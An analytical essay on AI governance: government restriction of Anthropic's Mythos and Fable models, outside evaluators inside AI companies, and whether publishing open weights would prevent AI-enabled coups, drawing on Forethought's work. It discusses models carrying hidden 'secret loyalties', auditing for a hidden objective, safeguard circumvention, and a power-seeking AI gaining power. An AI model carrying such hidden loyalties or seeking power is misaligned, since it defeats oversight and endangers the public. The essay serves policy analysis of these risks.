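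In April, Anthropic alone judged how dangerous the model was, chose the partners and set the conditions. The White House soon asked Anthropic not to widen access further, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials worried that Mythos might reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. They had no specific legal authority to block a release, so Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

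In June the executive branch went from requests to orders, deciding when Fable could return and which American organisations could have Mythos 5 first. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers that month at the government's request, Axios reported. Davidson and colleagues want governments to oversee AI companies, but with the legislature and more than one party involved. The order also barred foreign employees from using the models, which removed some of the staff who might have noticed misuse inside Anthropic. It did not bar American employees, so for two weeks the arrangement was closer to "one actor" than at any other time since April.

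Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that the law should set out a transparent and fair process for doing so. Such a process would fit Forethought's scheme better, provided the law also limited what the executive could do with the models it blocked.

### Is restriction worth it?

The security case for restriction depends on how long repairs take. Mythos could find flaws faster than people could verify, report and fix them, so an immediate public release would have given attackers many unrepaired flaws to exploit. The developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day it began in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months of June, possibly without safeguards. On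 that view, restriction provided a short period to prepare.

Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues against prolonged reliance on restriction because gated releases and export controls concentrate power over AI in a few companies and government agencies. The think tank also worries about the government's motives. The June order followed a public dispute over the military's use of Claude, and a government that can withdraw a model for safety reasons can also do so to punish a company. Other countries saw that the United States could cut them off without warning, which gives them a reason to choose Chinese AI.

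The Stimson Center also thinks restriction takes money and attention away from making computer systems more resilient. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the government's cybersecurity agency for 2027 while taking more control over access to AI. The center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, because no earlier model had been so capable.

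The two sides agree on more than the centre's title suggests. Glasswing was itself a resilience programme, and the flaws its partners found are evidence that a restricted release can make software safer. But Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it had invited only about 200 organisations to the programme. Giving so few a head start is hard to justify once they have had time to make repairs, especially if everyone else remains exposed.

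The security case for the June order is weaker than the case for the April restriction. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order kept nothing from attackers that they couldn't get from other models. It also took Mythos away from defenders for at least two weeks. The order led to a stronger classifier, but the government could have asked for that without withdrawing the model from everyone.

### Evaluators inside the companies

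Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access. In October, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

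Davidson and colleagues want auditors who are looking for secret loyalties to see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code, the history of changes to that code and other relevant logs. A hidden loyalty may leave clearer traces there than in anything the finished model does. If a company refuses outsiders this access, its own staff could do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one, but employees are less independent of the executives they may need to investigate.

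METR's position at Anthropic comes closer to this standard than testing a finished model from outside would. Whether it is enough to find a secret loyalty depends on which training records the six can read and whether an executive can hide a project from them. Redactions matter less if the evaluators have already seen the full evidence and can say publicly that something is missing. An agreed scope could be a bigger obstacle, because a company could try to exclude whatever it wanted to hide.

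## Would open weights prevent concentration?

Publishing a model's weights gives its abilities to everyone who can run it, but Forethought's researchers have not recommended this for the strongest systems. Davidson and colleagues write that making every capability public would do the most to stop a small group from having exclusive access, but they recommend sharing the dangerous ones only with trusted actors. They do not ask developers to publish weights anywhere in their report. A company can also make a capability public without publishing weights, by letting anyone use the model on the company's own servers, where its safeguards still apply.

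Their only comment on deliberately releasing weights is a footnote about a danger they left out of their analysis: someone could release a power-seeking AI system, let it gain power independently, and then have it hand that power back. They don't say how plausible this is.

### What Forethought's researchers have said

Davidson's longest discussion of open source was in an early 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He said his concerns about coups were a reason to have two or three leading projects instead of one, but not much of a reason to have ten, or for "open sourcing superhuman AI". He argued that a second developer can already check the first one's systems for secret loyalties.

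He was much more favourable to releasing weaker models. He thinks a developer should release a model by default if it can be very confident that the model won't cause an irreversible catastrophe. More people would benefit, control of the technology would be less concentrated, and safety researchers could study the model directly. Once there is even a small risk of such a catastrophe, he would go very slowly.

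Davidson also thought people worried about AI safety had been too keen on restriction. He called the early fears about open-sourcing GPT-2 misguided, and said safety research might have gained enormously if OpenAI had released GPT-4's weights from the start. Wiblin replied that it was still worth asking whether GPT-2 could be dangerous before releasing it. The two positions are compatible, since Davidson's default also depends on someone checking whether a model is dangerous.

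In August 2025 Davidson told AXRP that preventing open-source release might eventually be necessary, or might never be. He said this would depend on how far ahead closed models are, how quickly defences are ready, and what else an attacker needs to carry out a biological attack.

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, his co-author Rose Hadshar said she expects the best models to be proprietary or state-owned, so people using tools built on open-source models would still understand events less well than the most powerful organisations do. When the interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, listed widespread open sourcing among the ways to govern AI, Hadshar talked about national and international projects instead. She does support sharing capabilities and computing power more widely, and she particularly wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have excellent AI.

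### What publication would change

Davidson and colleagues don't apply their scheme to published weights, so the implications drawn here are inferences from their analysis.

The clearest benefit of open weights is that nobody could take the model away. In June 2026 a single government order led Anthropic to cut off every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An order like that could not have deleted copies people had already downloaded. An opposition party could also run an open model on its own machines and keep its plans private, whereas a developer that hosts a model can usually read what its users ask.

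Publishing weights would also weaken one advantage insiders have. Davidson and colleagues worry about an executive who obtains a copy of a model without guardrails. If the weights are public, anyone with the skill can train the guardrails away, so the executive's copy is no longer special. But army officers and ambitious politicians can then get an unrestricted adviser too. Davidson and colleagues think many potential plotters are opportunists, and give the example of a leader who considers a coup only after learning from such a model that seizing power would best achieve the leader's aims. Open weights would put more people in that position, though each would have less of an advantage over everyone else.

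Outsiders could also inspect the model more thoroughly. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people with access to a model's internals can search for inputs that would produce suspicious behaviour, which is more promising than guessing at prompts. But the weights are only part of what an auditor needs, and a developer can publish them while keeping the training data secret. The coup report cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which auditing teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

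Many copies of one model also don't provide independent checks, because if the developer has hidden a loyalty in the weights, everyone who downloads them gets the same loyalty. Davidson suggests that one company's AI should audit another's, but this works only if the two companies trained their systems separately.

Despite these benefits, publishing a model's weights would remove most of the controls that Davidson and colleagues rely on. Nobody logs or reviews what people do with a model they run on their own computers. The developer also can't repair the model's safeguards after publishing it. When Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic added a new classifier for every user, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using the old version.

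Staged access can still come before publication. A developer could give a hacking model to defenders, wait for them to repair their software, and then publish the weights. The developer would have to get the timing right, though, because it could not undo publication.

Open weights could also remove a check on governments. Davidson and colleagues consider contracts between AI companies and governments particularly promising because they are fairly easy to introduce and would address a significant part of the coup risk. A supplier's terms of service could forbid making military AI personally loyal to the president, and a government can't rewrite those terms on its own. But if a good enough model is available to download, the government doesn't need the supplier's agreement. Its own engineers could train the model to obey the president. They would still have to be willing, and the army would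 have to accept the result, but one company's refusal would matter much less.

### The same weights, unequal computing power

Even if everyone had the same weights, the people with the most computing power would get more from them, because they could run more copies and let each one work longer on a question. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leading developer might be able to run hundreds of millions of copies of an AI as good as the best humans at gaining power. If the developer's leader secretly diverted 1% of the computing power to planning a coup, that would be like having a million talented people work on the plan. A newspaper running the same weights on a few rented chips would have only a tiny fraction of that workforce for its investigations.

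Hadshar expects AI to strengthen the link between wealth and power because a billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies of an AI instead of finding, hiring and managing people. Human organisations also become hard to coordinate as they grow. Open weights remove the developer's fee and its right to refuse service, but not the cost of the chips.

Public computing power might therefore disperse power as much as public weights would. Davidson welcomed the British government's plan to build its own computing clusters as insurance against a power grab in the United States. Wiblin pointed out that Britain would still have far less computing power than America, and suggested that the clusters would help most if defenders can protect themselves without matching an attacker's. Nobody knows yet whether defenders will be able to do that with advanced AI, and the answer probably differs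 between tasks such as repairing software and stopping drones.

Open weights could also give smaller countries some protection from monopoly pricing. Davidson told AXRP that competition between American companies keeps down the price other countries pay for AI. A dictator who controlled all those companies could make them charge far more, because foreign buyers would have no other supplier. Buyers with open weights and some chips of their own would have an alternative, even if a worse one.

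### The cost of catching up

Open models usually have to catch up with closed ones. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to train a model of fixed ability falls threefold. If a frontier model costs $100 million to develop, and the cost of matching it falls as fast as the computing power required, then a year later matching it would cost about $33 million, while developing a new frontier model would cost $250 million.

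| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a new frontier model | $100 million | $250 million | $625 million |
| Matching the original model | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million |
| Matching the frontier model of a year earlier | – | $33 million | $83 million |

After two years, the leader spends about 56 times as much as a developer who only wants to match the original model. A developer who is content to stay one year behind spends $83 million, or about 13% of what the leader does. More generally:

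follower's cost ÷ leader's cost = 1 ÷ 7.5^L

Here L is the lag in years, and 7.5 is the product of the two rates, 2.5 and 3. Staying four months behind takes about half the leader's budget. This helps explain how the best open-weight models could be only months behind the best public ones in December 2026.

To stay a constant distance behind the leader, a follower still has to increase its budget 2.5-fold a year. A developer that spent $100 million every year would fall about five and a half months further behind each year. The calculation also assumes that followers learn about better training methods as soon as the leader does, which may stop being true if companies become more secretive.

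AI companies can also have better models internally than any available to the public. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it when the coup report appeared the following April. An open model that equalled the best public model that month could still have been well behind what OpenAI's staff were using.

A lag of a few months would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. In the rapid acceleration to which Davidson gives a 40% chance, an open developer that started four months behind and kept to the old pace would end up three years behind. On the figures above, three years of ordinary progress is equivalent to increasing computing power about 420-fold (7.5^3), so the follower would need roughly that much more to close the gap without learning the leader's new methods. Matching the model from two years ago would still cost only $11 million, but that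 model would be little help against someone using the new one.

How much open weights would help depends on whose weights are published. Weights from a developer that is well behind do little to end the leader's exclusive access. The leader's own weights would do much more, but they would also carry the greatest proliferation risk, and a leader planning a coup would not publish them voluntarily. Davidson's remark to AXRP leads to the same difficulty. Open release is safer when closed models are far ahead, because defenders have time to prepare before an open model has the same abilities, but a large lead also makes a coup easier.

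Older open models would still be useful for tasks that require a fixed level of ability. A journalist may need only a moderately good model to search thousands of procurement records, and it doesn't matter much if the government has a better one. Having the better model matters more in strategy or hacking, where each side is trying to outdo the other. Open weights are therefore likely to do more against slow abuses that leave a public record than against a sudden coup.

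### Have open models dispersed power so far?

*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a 2024 Nature paper by David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, argues that openness by itself does little to change who holds power over AI. Open models can make research more transparent and let other people build on a developer's work. But a few large companies still control most of the computing power, data and skilled labour needed to create the models and offer them at scale. Meta and Google also created the main software tools for building them, so outside developers' work could end up benefiting those companies.

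Their argument supports Hadshar's point about computing power, though it mainly concerns corporate power rather than coups. An open-weight model could leave the market just as concentrated and still help a legislator discover that an agency was buying robots loyal to the president. Whether openness breaks up an industry is a separate question from whether it gives people enough help to resist an illegal seizure of power.

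*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined who makes the open models that people download from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It used weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their early dominance to independent developers, community groups and, by 2025, Chinese companies. Longpre and colleagues thought the success of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen might be the start of a new concentration. They also found that developers were disclosing less about their training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for hidden loyalties.

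These figures show that large American companies could not keep control of open models, which is some evidence that openness lets new developers in. They are weaker evidence about power over AI as a whole. One person may download a model many times, and a company may download it once and serve millions of customers. The data also leave out people who use closed models through a developer's website. Many of the independent developers adapt models that somebody else trained, so they still depend on a few companies to produce the next ones.

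### The case for releasing everything

Every scheme short of full release needs someone to decide who counts as a trusted actor, and supporters of open weights can argue that this defeats the purpose. During a coup, that person might be the plotter or might be taking the plotter's orders. Access that looks secure in normal times could disappear when the opposition needs it. Access to Fable disappeared in June, though not because of a coup. On this view, published weights have an advantage because nobody can recall them.

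Supporters can also point out that Davidson ranks coups above terrorist attacks with AI-designed pathogens. If he is right, a policy that makes coups harder might be worth some extra risk of terrorism.

His ranking partly assumes that access to dangerous systems stays restricted. He told AXRP that society only has to keep those systems away from the few people who want mass death, which he thought would not be very hard. He said terrorism would become the larger danger only if developers made the systems available widely enough for even poorly resourced attackers to use them. Publishing the weights of a model that can design pathogens would make it that widely available. His ranking therefore can't justify such a release, though it does support publishing models that can't design pathogens.

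Other measures would make access harder to withdraw without giving it to everyone. Davidson suggests that countries building AI together store copies of the weights separately, so that the United States could not seize the weights and cut off the others. He has also suggested that companies deposit their weights in a secure facility, where investigators could test them years later with better methods. He told 80,000 Hours that a company could let a hundred of its employees use its AI for political strategy, along with a hundred members of each party in Congress and people in the executive, the intelligence services and the courts. A plotter would find it harder to cut off all of these people than just one.

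But if they all use the model through one company's servers, that company can cut them all off at once. They would be much safer if several of their institutions held the weights and had their own computing power, although each copy would give thieves another target. That risk seems too high for pathogen design, and Davidson would restrict such abilities completely. The case for publishing weights is much stronger for legal analysis, forecasting and political strategy, provided the developer can keep the dangerous abilities out of the model rather than merely train it to refuse.
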